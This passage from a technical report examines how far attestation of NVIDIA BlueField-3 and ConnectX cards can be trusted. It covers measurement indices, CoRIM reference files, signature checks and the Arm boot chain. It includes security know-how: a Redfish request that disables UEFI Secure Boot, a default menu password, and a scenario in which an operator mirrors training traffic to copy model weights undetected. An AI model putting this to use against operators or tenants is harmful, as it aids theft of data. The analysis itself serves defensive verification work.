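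The mismatches won't all appear at once either. NVIDIA added a separate activation step in the BlueField-3 firmware that accompanied version 3.2 of DOCA, its software kit for these cards, so an updated image stays inactive until the update program activates it. The operator may install the update on Monday and restart the servers over the following two weeks. During that time the verifier has to accept both the old and the new state, and keep track of which cards have moved to the new one, since those cards should not go back.

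Changes to settings are harder to judge than updates, because the same change can be innocent or hostile. Version 4.2.0 of the BlueField software revoked some old certificates for UEFI Secure Boot, which allows boot firmware to start only boot loaders and kernels signed by an enrolled key. NVIDIA warned that users would have to disable Secure Boot to return to an older image. An operator might do so because the new release broke a driver, but might also disable Secure Boot to load an unsigned kernel. If index 8 covers the Secure Boot setting, its value would change in the same way in both cases. NVIDIA doesn't specify whether index 8 covers this setting, so the setting could also change without affecting the measurements.

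Several other settings raise the same question. Since BMC release 26.01, for example, administrators have been able to set the Zero Trust restrictions on the server through Redfish, without logging in to the card's Linux system. If index 7 covers these restrictions, the verifier gets an alarm that looks the same whether an administrator tightens one, which is presumably welcome, or relaxes it.

If 2 percent of the cards fail each year, the verifier has to register about 82 replacements and 492 new hashes a year. For each replacement, it also has to decide whether to trust the new card's settings.

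The burden may be much lighter if the hashes contain no data unique to a card. Two cards with the same counters and settings would then return the same values, and a uniformly configured cluster might need only six values. The verifier could also spot a single card whose index 8 differs from the other 4,095, even without an earlier baseline. A developer can check whether the hashes contain card-specific data by comparing two new cards of the same model. If the cards return different hashes at every index from 5 to 10, the hashes probably include something like a serial number.

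### Security versions and debug tokens

The ConnectX-8 shows what a verifier is missing:

| Information | ConnectX-8, list 1.3.0 | BlueField-3, list 1.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware versions | Readable, indices 7 and 8 | None |
| Security version numbers of running firmware | Readable, indices 9 and 10 | None |
| Minimum security version numbers | Readable, index 18 | Perhaps inside the hashes at 5 and 6 |
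| Debug token status | Readable, index 14 | None; perhaps inside a hash from 7 to 10 |
| FWIDs | Indices 15 and 16, and in the certificates | In the certificates only |
| Firmware configuration with reference values | Indices 3 to 6 | None |
| Instance-based hashes | 1 | 6 |
| Entries with reference values | 17 of 20 | 5 of 11 |

**Security versions.** A rollback counter normally holds the lowest security version that a device will still accept, so indices 5 and 6 probably correspond to the minimum numbers at index 18 on the ConnectX-8 and probably don't contain the running firmware's security version. Without that version, the verifier can compare the firmware hashes with a list of releases, as on a ConnectX-7.

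The minimum is harder to recover. If two BlueField-3 cards run the same corrected NIC firmware but only one would refuse a downgrade, their evidence would differ only at index 5. A verifier that had never seen either value could not tell which card would refuse the downgrade.

NVIDIA could largely fix this by publishing exactly what the card hashes. A counter has few possible values, so if index 5 were the hash of a single one-byte counter, the verifier could compute all 256 possible hashes and see which matched. Including an identifier the verifier knows in the hash would not make this much harder. Without the format, the verifier would have to guess the number of counters, their order and any other data in the hash.

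**Debug tokens.** A token that loads special debug firmware should change one of the firmware hashes, so the verifier would find no matching reference value. A token that unlocks functions in the normal firmware is more worrying because it might leave indices 2, 3 and 4 unchanged. It is unclear whether such a token would change one of the security configuration hashes. NVIDIA classifies all four of these hashes as hardware configuration, which suggests they cover fuses and similar permanent settings, whereas a token may be active only until the next restart.

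A developer who has a token could apply it to a test card, query the card, restart it and query it again. If nothing changes at any index, the measurements can't rule out an active token of that kind. Until someone runs this test, a verifier shouldn't treat a stable baseline as evidence that debugging is off.

NVIDIA added a debug token entry to later lists for the ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8, so it may do the same for the BlueField-3. If it did, the verifier would see a new list version at index 1.

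A verifier has to read the BlueField-3's FWIDs from the certificates that NVIDIA describes. FWID-1 should be the same on every card with the same runtime firmware, so the verifier can compare it across the cluster. A card with matching firmware hashes but a different FWID-1 is worth investigating.

### The BMC's own measurements

Bluefield_ERoT, the target that reports on the BMC, is the CEC1736 chip, which also controls how the BMC starts. According to NVIDIA, since release 23.10 the chip has reset the BMC if it doesn't finish booting within eight minutes. If a firmware update is in progress when the time runs out, the chip restores the previous BMC firmware. An old firmware hash can therefore result from a failed update.

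NVIDIA doesn't publish a measurement list specifically for this chip. NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* describes a list of 64 entries for the corresponding chips on its switch trays, where a BMC is one of the components that such a chip can protect. Its most useful entries are these:

| Index | Content | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Type of protected component, for example "BMC" | Yes |
| 4 | Hash of the security chip's running firmware | Yes |
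| 16 | Hash of the component's anti-rollback fuses | Yes |
| 18 | Security version number of the component's active firmware | Yes |
| 51 | Debug token status and number of installations | Yes |
| 62 | Hash of the component firmware that booted | Yes |

NVIDIA publishes a reference value even for the BlueField-3's anti-rollback fuses, which shows that a hash of such fuses can be the same on many devices. Index 51 is better than the debug word on a ConnectX-8 because it counts token installations. If the count survives a restart, a verifier could detect a token that someone installed and removed between two checks.

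The list may not apply to a BlueField because it covers chip firmware 01.04.0009.0000 and later, and the BlueField's chip had version 00.02.0152.0000 in release 23.10. NVIDIA also warns verifiers to take the structure from each release's reference values and not assume it is fixed. But those values may not exist for the BlueField's BMC, since the BlueField-3 list assigns its reference values to only two groups, the NIC and the rest of the chip. A verifier can query a real card to check whether index 2 contains "BMC". If it finds no reference values, it has to make a baseline for this target as well.

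The switch tray chips keep two copies of the firmware, and after an update they take a few minutes to copy the new version into the second slot. NVIDIA's reference values are for chips whose two copies match, so a check during those minutes may fail. If the BlueField's chip works the same way, the verifier should wait and repeat the check with a new nonce.

The 64 entries cover firmware, keys, fuses and debugging. None covers the BMC's user accounts or passwords, so even a perfect result doesn't show who can use the BMC to change the DPU's software.

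### When support arrived

NVIDIA announced attestation for the BlueField-3 long before it described the measurements as available. In the first version of its guide, from August 2023, NVIDIA wrote that the feature "is introduced" in the BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7. NVIDIA (2025) repeated this in version 2.0, in January of that year. The later record is less tidy:

| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | BMC release 25.04 adds SPDM attestation through Redfish for "BlueField NIC" and the BMC's security chip |
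| December 2025 | Version 4.0 of the guide has the 11-entry list, with the note "Support will be available in a future release" |
| March 2026 | Version 5.0 has the same list and the same note |
| Undated, after version 5.0 | Version 6.0 has the list without the note |

The April 2025 release described in NVIDIA's BMC notes let verifiers send requests to the card. This doesn't establish that the card returned all 11 measurements at that time, and it is unclear from the name "BlueField NIC" whether the Arm entries were included. NVIDIA still listed the measurements as future work in December 2025 and March 2026.

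NVIDIA expected to offer reference values for the BlueField-3 from April 2025 as CoRIM files, the format it uses for its network cards. But according to IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, which examined NVIDIA's online service that month, only the ConnectX-7 had files in this format. Version 4.14.0 of the BlueField software later connected the BlueField-3's attestation to the service. NVIDIA gives no date for that version, but the software uses the November 2025 release of DPDK, a networking library, or a newer one. NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*, part of version 6.0 of the guide, lists files for the BlueField-3 as available.

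None of these documents names the first firmware version that returns the full list. The BlueField-3 firmware notes in DOCA 2.10, 3.0 and 3.2 don't mention SPDM. Support most likely became official between March 2026 and the publication of version 6.0, although the note may have stayed in the document after the problem was fixed, since version 5.0 still contained the forecast for April 2025 almost a year after that date.

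A verifier therefore has to test the firmware it intends to accept. The card should return all 11 entries and list version 1.0.0, which appears at index 1 as the bytes `00 00 00 01`. If an older card returns something else, the operator may have an honest reason, but the verifier has no evidence about the missing entries and should ask for an update.

A firmware update may also give a tenant a better way to request measurements. NVIDIA added SPDM attestation over PCI Express in the BlueField-3 firmware for DOCA 3.5, so a server can now reach the card's PSC directly. A tenant that controls the whole server can bypass the operator's BMC, although the risk of a relay by hostile NIC firmware remains. NVIDIA's notes don't specify which PCI Express mechanism the card uses or which program on the server sends the request.

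## Comparing the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values

NVIDIA publishes the expected measurements for its network cards in files called Concise Reference Integrity Manifests (CoRIMs), each of which covers one firmware release. The verifier has to find the right file, check that NVIDIA signed it, and compare its values with the card's measurements. It also needs its own rules for any measurements the file leaves out.

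### What a CoRIM contains

The files use CBOR, a compact binary format for JSON-like data. According to NVIDIA, each CoRIM holds one or more Concise Module Identifiers (CoMIDs), which list reference values for a device's hardware and firmware. The signature uses COSE, a standard for signing CBOR data. The format also allows unsigned files, which a verifier should refuse.

In April 2025, IETF decoded one of these files, for ConnectX-7 firmware 28.39.4082. It is only 667 bytes long. These are its main contents, with the hashes shortened:

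```
CoRIM      ConnectX-7_28.39.4082
  Signer's certificate: link and SHA-256 thumbprint
  CoMID    15b3102115b3003300-28.39.4082
    Vendor NVIDIA
    Key 1  00 00 00 01
    Key 2  SHA-512  f8 f6 ea 6f ...
    Key 3  SHA-512  05 98 af 8e ...
    Key 4  SHA-512  52 cf 17 2e ...
    Key 5  SHA-512  6a c2 ed c7 ...
```

NVIDIA's *CoRIM and CoMID Identifiers* specifies that a CoMID's name combines the card's PCI numbers with the firmware version. Here the vendor is 15b3, the device 1021, the subsystem vendor 15b3 and the subsystem 0033, followed by a byte that NVIDIA defines. A ConnectX-8 reports such numbers with the lowest byte first, so a card using that layout would return this identity as `b3 15 21 10 b3 15 33 00 00`. Software has to swap the bytes in each of the four PCI numbers before looking for the matching CoMID.

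The reference values themselves identify only the vendor, not the product. The IETF criticizes this because software that loads many NVIDIA files into one database can no longer sort the values by product. A verifier should keep the files separate and select the right one by its identifier.

A BlueField-3 file has separate CoMIDs for the NIC and the SoC (system on a chip, here meaning the rest of the BlueField chip). NVIDIA puts the PSC firmware hash in the SoC CoMID and the list version in both. The Arm firmware hash most likely belongs in the SoC CoMID too. According to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 DPU* (2026), the file follows the card's measurement list, so its keys should equal the index numbers the card returns.

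### An unfinished standard

NVIDIA follows draft 06 of the CoRIM format and warns that this may change once the IETF finalizes the specification. That draft, *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024), was incomplete, with a "content missing" note at the start of its description of reference values. The latest version, draft 12 (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 1, 2026. It is in last call, when the working group asks for final objections, and is not yet a standard.

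The bytes of the ConnectX-7 example don't fully agree with either draft:

| Feature | Draft 06 | Draft 12 | ConnectX-7 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer markers (CBOR tags) 500 and 502 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Content type in the signed header | application/corim-unsigned+cbor | application/rim+cbor | application/rim+cbor |
| Key identifier in the signed header | Required | Optional | Absent |
| Tag 501 on the signed content | Required | Required | Absent |
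| Code for SHA-512 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A strict parser for either draft would therefore reject a genuine NVIDIA file. IETF removed the two outer tags and could then read the file with cocli, an open-source tool. Removing them does no harm because they lie outside the signed data.

If NVIDIA moves to the finished standard, software that accepts only the old tags will stop with an error. The new format also lets a signer give its name in a different header field. The change should not affect the hashes, because draft 12 takes its hash format from IETF's *EAT Measured Component* (2026), which uses the same registry of algorithm numbers as draft 06.

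NVIDIA might also add a profile (an identifier for vendor-specific rules), which the IETF found missing from the example. Both drafts require software to reject the whole file if the software doesn't recognize its profile. A verifier should be ready for such failures after a routine firmware update and treat an unreadable file as a failed check.

### Finding the right file

NVIDIA distributes the files through its Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service. As NVIDIA's *Get RIM IDs* explains, anyone can request the list of files without logging in and filter it by device type and format. The device types include "cx" for ConnectX and "bf" for BlueField. A verifier sends two requests:

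```
GET /v1/rim/ids?device_type=bf&rim_format=CORIM
GET /v1/rim/<identifier>
```

The identifier of the ConnectX-7 example is `NV_NIC_FIRMWARE_CX7_28.39.4082-LTS_MCX713104AC-ADA`, which contains the device, the firmware version and the card's part number. The version has the suffix "LTS" in the identifier but not inside the file, so it is safer to pick an identifier from the list than to construct one.

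The part number may have to come from the operator or from the label on the card. If it is accidentally wrong, the measurements usually won't match the reference values. The verifier can catch some of these mistakes earlier by comparing the PCI numbers in the CoMID's name with those the card signed.

The second request returns the file in text encoding, with a SHA-256 hash and the date of the last update. The hash can reveal a damaged download, but a forger could replace both the file and the hash. The CoRIM's own signature protects against forgery, so the verifier can accept a copy from anybody, including the operator. An inspector can therefore work from stored files when a site has no Internet connection.

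Version 6.0 of NVIDIA's guide lists files for four cards:

| Card | Where NVIDIA publishes the files | Reference values |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-7 | RIM service and firmware packages | List version and four firmware hashes in the 2025 example |
| ConnectX-8 | RIM service and firmware packages | 17 of the 20 entries in use |
| ConnectX-9 | RIM service and firmware packages | 16 of the 20 entries in use |
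| BlueField-3 | RIM service | 5 of 11 entries |

NVIDIA's *Customer Affecting Changes* announced that the service has ConnectX files starting with ConnectX-7 firmware 28.48.1000, and that NVIDIA will stop bundling them with the firmware in a later release. The service also had a file for at least one much older release, since IETF found its example there.

NVIDIA's guide states that files are available for the BlueField-3 but doesn't list the firmware releases they cover. The first request above would show which ones have files. If the operator's release has no file, the verifier can't confirm any of the three firmware hashes and should ask the operator to install a release that has one.

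### Checking NVIDIA's signature

NVIDIA's *COSE Validation* describes a chain of three certificates. A root authority certifies a sub-authority for one product, which certifies the product's signer, and the signer's key signs the CoRIM. The file contains a link to the signer's certificate and a hash of it, called a thumbprint. The verifier can proceed as follows:

1. It downloads the signer's certificate and compares its hash with the thumbprint.
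2. It checks the signatures on the certificates up to NVIDIA's CoRIM root, using a copy of the root that it obtained independently of the file and the operator.
3. It checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the signer's certificate or the one above it.
4. It checks the COSE signature with the signer's public key.

Without step 2, the other steps would be worthless, because an attacker could sign false reference values with a new key and include a link to its own certificate and that certificate's thumbprint. Birkholz and colleagues call such links "purely advisory" in the 2026 draft, and a verifier that already has the right certificate doesn't need to follow the link.

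In the IETF's example, the signer's certificate names the ConnectX-7 and gives addresses for checking revocation. If the BlueField-3 has its own signer, as NVIDIA's description suggests, a verifier can reject a BlueField-3 file signed by the ConnectX-7 signer.

The certificate is valid from the start of 2025 to the end of 2039, and the file itself has no expiry date. A file for an outdated release can therefore pass all four steps for years, so the verifier has to keep its own list of acceptable releases.

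### Comparing the entries

The verifier compares the list version first, because NVIDIA has changed what some entries mean, such as index 14 on the ConnectX-8. If the card's list version differs from the reference file's, the verifier has probably chosen the wrong file.

It then compares each remaining value with the entry at the same index. For a hash, the algorithm, the length and every byte must agree. The possible results are:

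| Result | What the verifier should do |
|---|---|
| The values are equal | Accept the entry |
| The values differ | Fail the card |
| The file has a value, but the card returned no entry | Fail the card |
| The card returned an entry that the file leaves out | Apply a local policy |

Comparing measurements with reference values by number alone would fail every genuine ConnectX-7 at index 1, so this card needs an exception. Key 1 of NVIDIA's reference file holds the list version, but the card reports its fuses and straps at index 1 and the list version, if it has one, at index 6. The four firmware hashes are at 2 to 5 in both. A developer should check the numbering against a real card, particularly for newer lists, which have more entries.

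General-purpose CoRIM software can make the opposite error and accept modified firmware. In the procedure that Birkholz and colleagues recommend, the software first records what the device reported. If a reference value matches, the software marks the device's claim as "corroborated" by the manufacturer. If not, the claim stays unmarked, and a separate policy determines whether this matters. A policy that checks only for error messages would miss the mismatch. The policy should instead list every entry that must be corroborated, which on a BlueField-3 means indices 1 to 4 and 11.

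The verifier also needs a rule for entries without a reference value, such as comparing them with the baseline taken at the card's intake. NVIDIA's signature on the CoRIM doesn't cover these rules, which are the verifier's own.

### A BlueField-3 with one mismatch

Suppose a BMC reports that a BlueField-3 runs release B. The verifier downloads the file for that release, checks its signature and compares the values below. The hashes are invented and shortened to two digits.

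| Index | Content | From the card | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List version | 1.0.0 | 1.0.0 | Match |
| 2 | PSC firmware | 5e | 5e | Match |
| 3 | NIC firmware | b7 | b7 | Match |
| 4 | Arm firmware | c4 | 81 | Mismatch |
| 5–10 | Instance-based hashes | Same as at intake | Baseline, not in the file | No change |
| 11 | Device identifier | Right model | Right model | Match |

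The verifier fails the card and then searches NVIDIA's other BlueField-3 files for c4.

Suppose it finds c4 in the file for the older release A, which has the same PSC firmware. The card is then running firmware from two releases. An administrator may have updated only the NIC firmware, or the Arm update may have failed. But an operator that knows of a flaw in release A's Arm firmware might also keep that firmware deliberately, to get into the card later. The hashes are the same in all these cases.

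The remedy is also the same. The operator installs release B completely and restarts the card, and the verifier sends a new nonce and checks for 81 at index 4. This makes the card acceptable from then on, but it doesn't show what the card did before the repair, so a tenant should treat any training data that passed through it earlier as exposed.

If c4 is in none of the files, innocent explanations are less common. NVIDIA may have given the operator a test release without publishing a file for it, or the server's maker may have ordered a special version. The published value could also be wrong. The CoRIM format allows corrections through a new CoMID that has a higher version number or declares that it replaces the old one, which the verifier must then ignore.

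The hostile explanation is that somebody has modified the Arm firmware. On a card that enforces secure boot, this would require a way around the signature check, such as a stolen signing key or a debug token. The unchanged hashes at indices 5 to 10 don't rule that out, because NVIDIA doesn't specify everything they cover. The verifier should ask NVIDIA whether it recognizes c4. An inspector who suspects tampering should also copy the card's flash storage before anyone reinstalls the firmware, which would destroy the evidence.

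A verifier would miss the mixture of releases A and B if it collected every hash that NVIDIA has published for the BlueField-3 into one list and accepted any card whose hashes were all on it. The operator could then combine the most vulnerable component of each release. The verifier should require all values to come from the same file, and allow a mixture only if it has decided that the particular combination is safe.

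### Software for the verifier

The documentation for NVIDIA's attestation software doesn't cover these cards. The software kit lets a program collect evidence and check it, either locally or through a remote service. Its only two device types are GPUs and NVSwitch, the switch chip that connects GPUs to each other. In July 2026, the contents of NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK C++* included examples for both types but none for network cards.

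It is slightly less clear whether the remote service covers network cards. NVIDIA describes it as verifying "GPUs and platforms", and a platform could include its network cards. But in late 2024, NVIDIA's *Attestation API V3* listed functions only for GPUs and switches. Nothing in these documents suggests that a user can submit evidence from a ConnectX or BlueField and receive a result, so a verifier has to assemble its own software.

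Veraison, an open-source project for attestation software, maintains cocli, which can display CoRIM files and verify their signatures. Birkholz and colleagues list its code as compatible with draft 06, the version NVIDIA follows, but rate its maturity as "alpha". The developer still has to write the NVIDIA-specific code that parses each card's certificates, decodes the signed measurements, handles the exceptions in each list, and applies the local policy.

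A tenant or inspector who writes this software can keep the evidence, the CoRIM and the result, so another party can repeat the comparison later. If NVIDIA's remote service accepted these cards, the tenant or inspector would have to trust its answer or repeat the checks anyway.

They also reveal less to NVIDIA. NVIDIA states in its privacy notice for GPU attestation that it collects IP addresses and the device's unique identity. A verifier needs to name only a firmware release and a part number to download a CoRIM, and with a stored copy it doesn't need to send a request.

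### What a match means

If every reference value matches, the card reported firmware that NVIDIA released for that model. This rules out firmware that the operator modified before the card measured it, as long as the chip measures and signs correctly.

Firmware that matches NVIDIA's reference value can still have flaws. NVIDIA computes that value from the firmware it ships, including any bugs. Discovering a bug later changes neither the card's hash nor the published value, so the comparison still succeeds. Recording the exact release with each result, rather than just "passed", lets a verifier identify which earlier results it has to reconsider when a serious flaw is discovered.

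An inspector also can't use NVIDIA's CoRIMs to test whether the company has hidden a function in an official release.

Publishing the files makes it harder to build a special firmware version for one customer, because its hashes would not match the public file. NVIDIA could still give different files to different people. Its service accepts an optional login and has an error message for insufficient permissions, so some files may be available only to certain users. Two verifiers can check whether they received different files for the same release by comparing the files' SHA-256 hashes.

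## What the evidence shows about the software on the Arm cores

Index 4, the "Hash of ARM Firmware", is the only one of the five reference values for a BlueField-3 that describes code running on the Arm cores, and NVIDIA doesn't define the term. If "Arm firmware" covers only the code that runs before Linux, the operator can run any Linux system and the hash will still match. The card's boot process is the best guide to what the term covers.

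### From the boot ROM to UEFI

The PSC and the Arm cores both start from code in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, the ROM code reads a public key from outside the chip and checks it against a hash in the chip's fuses. It then uses the key to authenticate the first code it loads, and each stage checks the next before starting it.

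The error messages and logs in NVIDIA's *Software Installation and Upgrade* show the order on a BlueField-3:

1. The PSC's ROM loads and authenticates a first boot stage, PSC BL1, and the PSC firmware follows. If the PSC firmware fails to start, the Arm cores stop too.
2. BL2 sets up the card's memory and loads the later stages. It belongs to Arm Trusted Firmware (ATF), the lowest layer of software on the Arm cores.
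3. BL31, another part of ATF, starts next. It stays active while Linux runs and has more privileges than Linux.
4. UEFI initializes the storage and network devices, finds an operating system and starts it.

A boot file can also contain BL32, a small trusted operating system that could host a firmware TPM. NVIDIA's sample file doesn't have one.

NVIDIA signs all these stages. An operator can follow NVIDIA's instructions to build its own ATF and UEFI from source, but a production card should refuse to run them because their signature doesn't chain back to the key in the card's fuses. The operator can therefore choose only versions that NVIDIA has signed and that the card's rollback counters still allow.

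Within that limit, software on the Arm cores can switch versions by selecting which of two boot partitions the card uses at the next restart. Both partitions are in the card's flash storage, and each has room for a copy of ATF and UEFI. An administrator can also set a timer during an update, for example 60 seconds. If the new version hasn't started Linux by then, the card restarts from the old partition. An old hash at index 4 may therefore mean that an update failed and the card recovered by itself.

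Some cards have a chip in the "Secured (development)" state, which accepts boot files signed with a development key, whereas a production chip accepts only those signed with the production key. A command on the card displays this state, but the PSC doesn't sign the command's output, and no entry in the measurement list reports the state in readable form. An inspector should ask how development chips' certificates differ from those of production chips, since anyone who holds the development key could presumably run their own ATF on a development chip.

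### From UEFI to the network services

In the standard installation, UEFI starts shim, a small boot loader signed by Microsoft. Shim checks and starts GRUB, which shows the boot menu and loads the Linux kernel. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, signs GRUB and the kernel. The kernel loads drivers, some of them signed by NVIDIA, and mounts the root file system, which contains ordinary programs and their settings. Some of those programs start the containers and network services that direct traffic.

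Two separate checks cover the software that boots on the Arm cores. The chip's own secure boot checks ATF and UEFI, and judging by NVIDIA's description, an operator can't turn it off on a production card. UEFI Secure Boot, which the operator can turn off, checks the boot loaders, the kernel and its drivers. NVIDIA's documentation for version 4.7.0 of the BlueField software is therefore misleading where it says that ATF, UEFI, the Linux kernel and the drivers must all be signed to boot.

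Neither check covers the root file system. Ubuntu's package manager verifies signatures when it installs a program, but an administrator can change the files afterwards or install software from elsewhere.

| Stage | Who signs it in the standard installation | What the operator can replace it with | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Nobody; fixed in the chip | Nothing | None; part of the root of trust |
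| PSC BL1 and PSC firmware | NVIDIA | Another NVIDIA-signed version | Index 2 for the firmware; FWID-0 and probably FWID-1 |
| BL2, BL31 and any BL32 | NVIDIA | Another NVIDIA-signed version | Probably index 4 |
| UEFI | NVIDIA | Another NVIDIA-signed version | Probably index 4 |
| Shim | Microsoft | Any boot loader | Probably none |
| GRUB | Canonical | Any boot loader | Probably none |
| Linux kernel and drivers | Canonical and NVIDIA | Any kernel and drivers | Probably none |
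| Root file system | Nobody | Any files | None known |
| Containers and network services | No check at boot | Any programs | None known |

FWID-1 might also include part of ATF. It is unlikely to include Linux, because a routine kernel update would then change the key that signs the measurements.

### Where "Arm firmware" probably ends

Index 4 most likely covers ATF and UEFI but nothing that runs after them. This is an inference, but NVIDIA's use of the word "firmware" supports it. *Updating Platform Firmware* describes a file that updates the "Arm pre-boot code (i.e., Arm trusted firmware and UEFI)". *Update and Recovery* distinguishes a full bundle, which contains firmware, the Arm operating system and DOCA, from a bundle with firmware only. In both documents, Linux is separate from the firmware.

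The reference value also suggests that index 4 does not cover the Linux kernel on the Arm cores. NVIDIA publishes one expected hash at index 4 for a whole firmware release, which works only if the measured bytes are identical on every card with that release. Linux systems on these cards vary too much for that. NVIDIA's *Programming* says that users typically bring the kernel and files of their own distribution, such as Yocto, Red Hat or Ubuntu. Even two cards with the same Ubuntu image differ once one of them receives a security patch. If index 4 covered the kernel, a card would fail attestation after a kernel update.

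The storage layout is a third reason. The card's hardware streams ATF and UEFI from a boot partition before any operating system runs. Linux is in a different area, which only a driver can read. It may instead come over the network, in which case the card has no stored copy for the PSC to hash. UEFI could hash the kernel and report the result to the PSC, but NVIDIA describes no such step.

However, the boot file that installs a new system on the card includes a Linux kernel and a temporary file system, which take up about 25 and 521 megabytes in one of NVIDIA's examples. If the PSC hashes the complete boot file, index 4 would cover this Linux system while the installer is running. It would no longer cover Linux after the next restart, when the card loads only ATF and UEFI from its boot partition and then starts the installed system from storage.

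Coverage could also end before UEFI, or omit some of the settings in the boot file, such as the arguments that UEFI passes to the kernel. NVIDIA's list of boot file contents includes certificates for ATF and UEFI but none for these arguments. A kernel argument can select a different root file system, so it matters for verification whether the hash includes these arguments.

NVIDIA has published nothing that settles the question, and there seems to be no public test either. A developer with one BlueField-3 could answer most of it in a day or two by changing one thing at a time, restarting the card and requesting all the measurements:

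| Change | Expected result if index 4 covers ATF and UEFI only |
|---|---|
| Install another signed kernel | No change |
| Add a program or a container | No change |
| Start an older ATF and UEFI from the second boot partition | Index 4 changes |
| Change the kernel arguments in the boot file | Unclear |
| Start the card from an installation file that contains Linux | Unclear |
| Turn off UEFI Secure Boot | Index 4 stays the same; index 8 unclear |

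If a new kernel changes index 4, the inference is wrong. The developer should install only the kernel package for this test, because a larger software update may also prepare new firmware for the next restart, which would change the hash for an unrelated reason.

The answer may depend on the release. In version 4.16.0 of the BlueField software, NVIDIA added a measurement index for NIC mode, which isn't in the 11-entry list. The developer should therefore test the version the operator uses.

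### Keys that the operator controls

The card ships with UEFI Secure Boot enabled. NVIDIA's *Arm OS Secure Boot (Configured from UEFI)* lists four preinstalled certificates. Two are for managing the keys. The platform key (PK) gives its owner final authority over the keys, and the key exchange key (KEK) authorizes changes to db, the list of accepted signers. The other two certificates are in db, one from NVIDIA and one from Microsoft.

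NVIDIA recommends leaving the check on, but it also gives operators instructions for changing what the card accepts:

- The operator can add a machine owner key (MOK) to shim. It generates a key pair, imports the certificate with one command, restarts the card and confirms the change on the console. The card then accepts kernels and drivers that the operator signed itself.
- It can replace the PK, KEK and db certificates with its own. NVIDIA supplies a script that packs them into an update file for UEFI. The operator has to turn UEFI Secure Boot off for this step, and the new PK turns it back on.
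- It can turn the check off in the UEFI menu. A password protects the menu, and the default password is "bluefield".

These methods require access to each card's console or its Linux system, which is tedious in a large cluster. Redfish removes that obstacle. In its release notes, NVIDIA describes support for changing all UEFI Secure Boot settings remotely and "at scale". One request to the BMC is enough to turn the check off:

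```
PATCH /redfish/v1/Systems/Bluefield/SecureBoot
      { "SecureBootEnable": false }
```

The Arm system then has to restart twice, once for UEFI to read the request and once for the setting to take effect. According to NVIDIA's *BIOS Secure Boot Configuration*, the Redfish setting overrides the one in the UEFI menu. An administrator can also use Redfish to add a certificate to db, add the hash of a single program, or delete the PK. Deleting the PK turns UEFI Secure Boot off and returns the card to setup mode.

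A tenant therefore learns little from knowing that UEFI Secure Boot is on. A card with the operator's key in db reports "SecureBoot enabled" just like a card with the original keys, even if the operator signed a kernel that copies traffic. The report comes from Linux or the BMC and the PSC doesn't sign it, so a dishonest operator could also fake it.

### Would index 8 change?

Such a change probably wouldn't affect the hash of the Arm security configuration at index 8, because that hash covers hardware configuration, whereas UEFI keeps its settings as variables in a small rewritable memory chip. The hash more likely covers the settings that a command on the BlueField-3 prints. These show whether the Arm side is in its secured state, whether the chip's own secure boot is on, and whether the chip is set to use the production or the development key.

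This is also an inference, and the test with UEFI Secure Boot turned off would check it. Index 8 has no reference value, so even if it did change, the verifier couldn't tell whether the operator had disabled Secure Boot, added its own key, or removed Microsoft's certificate so that fewer kernels can start.

An operator can copy traffic without changing these settings. It can keep the original keys and the Canonical-signed Ubuntu kernel, log in as an administrator, and start a program that copies the traffic. NVIDIA advertises that customers can run any Linux-based application on the card.

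### Two DPUs, one of them copying traffic

Suppose two servers each have the same model of BlueField-3 in DPU mode. Both cards run the same NVIDIA firmware release and the standard Ubuntu image, and UEFI Secure Boot is on with the original keys. The first card runs only a stock network service, which directs the training traffic between the server and the network.

The second card runs the same service and one extra program, which the operator installed yesterday without a restart. The program adds a rule to the embedded switch that sends the Arm cores a copy of each packet in a chosen flow, while the originals continue to their destination. The training job still gets all its data and might not slow down noticeably.

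The theft can be small compared with the card's normal traffic. For example, the server might save 60 gigabytes of model weights to network storage without encrypting them. If the second card can write to its 128-gigabyte drive as fast as the weights arrive, it can store a full copy. The program could then send the copy out through the card's 1-gigabit management port, without using the training network. At full speed, this would take 60 × 8 = 480 seconds, or eight minutes.

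A verifier now requests all 11 measurements from both cards:

| Index | Content | Does the extra program have to change it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List version | No, both cards run the same release |
| 2 | PSC firmware | No, the program runs on the Arm cores |
| 3 | NIC firmware | No, the program changes a rule in the switch and leaves its firmware alone |
| 4 | Arm firmware | No, ATF and UEFI are the same |
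| 5 | NIC rollback counters | No, the operator installed no firmware |
| 6 | Arm rollback counters | No, for the same reason |
| 7 | NIC security configuration | Probably not, since an ordinary switch rule needs no special setting |
| 8 | Arm security configuration | No, UEFI Secure Boot and its keys are unchanged |
| 9 | Security configuration, PSC first mutable code | No, the program doesn't touch the PSC |
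| 10 | Security configuration, PSC runtime firmware | No, for the same reason |
| 11 | Device identifier | No, the cards are the same model |

The FWIDs in the certificates also agree. The two cards' signatures differ because each card has its own device key. The instance-based hashes may also differ between cards, so the verifier can compare the second card's measurements with those from the same card last week. All 11 values should be unchanged.

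This result hardly depends on what "Arm firmware" means. If index 4 also covered the Linux kernel, the cards would still match, because they run the same kernel. A measurement would have to cover the root file system and every container to reveal the program. It would also have to be taken after the program was added, since a hash from the last boot can't include anything added later.

### What operators run on these cards

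A stock network service is a substantial piece of software. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (July 2026), a guide for operators, describes an installation with two servers, each with one BlueField-3. The DOCA Platform Framework (DPF) manages the cards and uses Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, to install and update the software on the Arm cores.

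One of the services is Host-Based Networking (HBN), which turns the DPU into a router. It runs in a container on the Arm cores, and NVIDIA's design sends all the server's workload traffic through it. The guide tests this with RDMA, a form of direct memory transfer that training clusters use. The card's hardware can move most packets, but the container's software determines where they go.

The other service, Argus, looks for attacks on the server. It reads parts of the server's memory through the DPU and analyzes them, without needing software installed on the server or approval from its user. It can list new processes, detect connections an intruder uses to control the server, and compute SHA-256 hashes of running programs and their libraries. So the operator can get hashes of the programs a tenant runs, but the tenant gets no hashes of the programs on the DPU.

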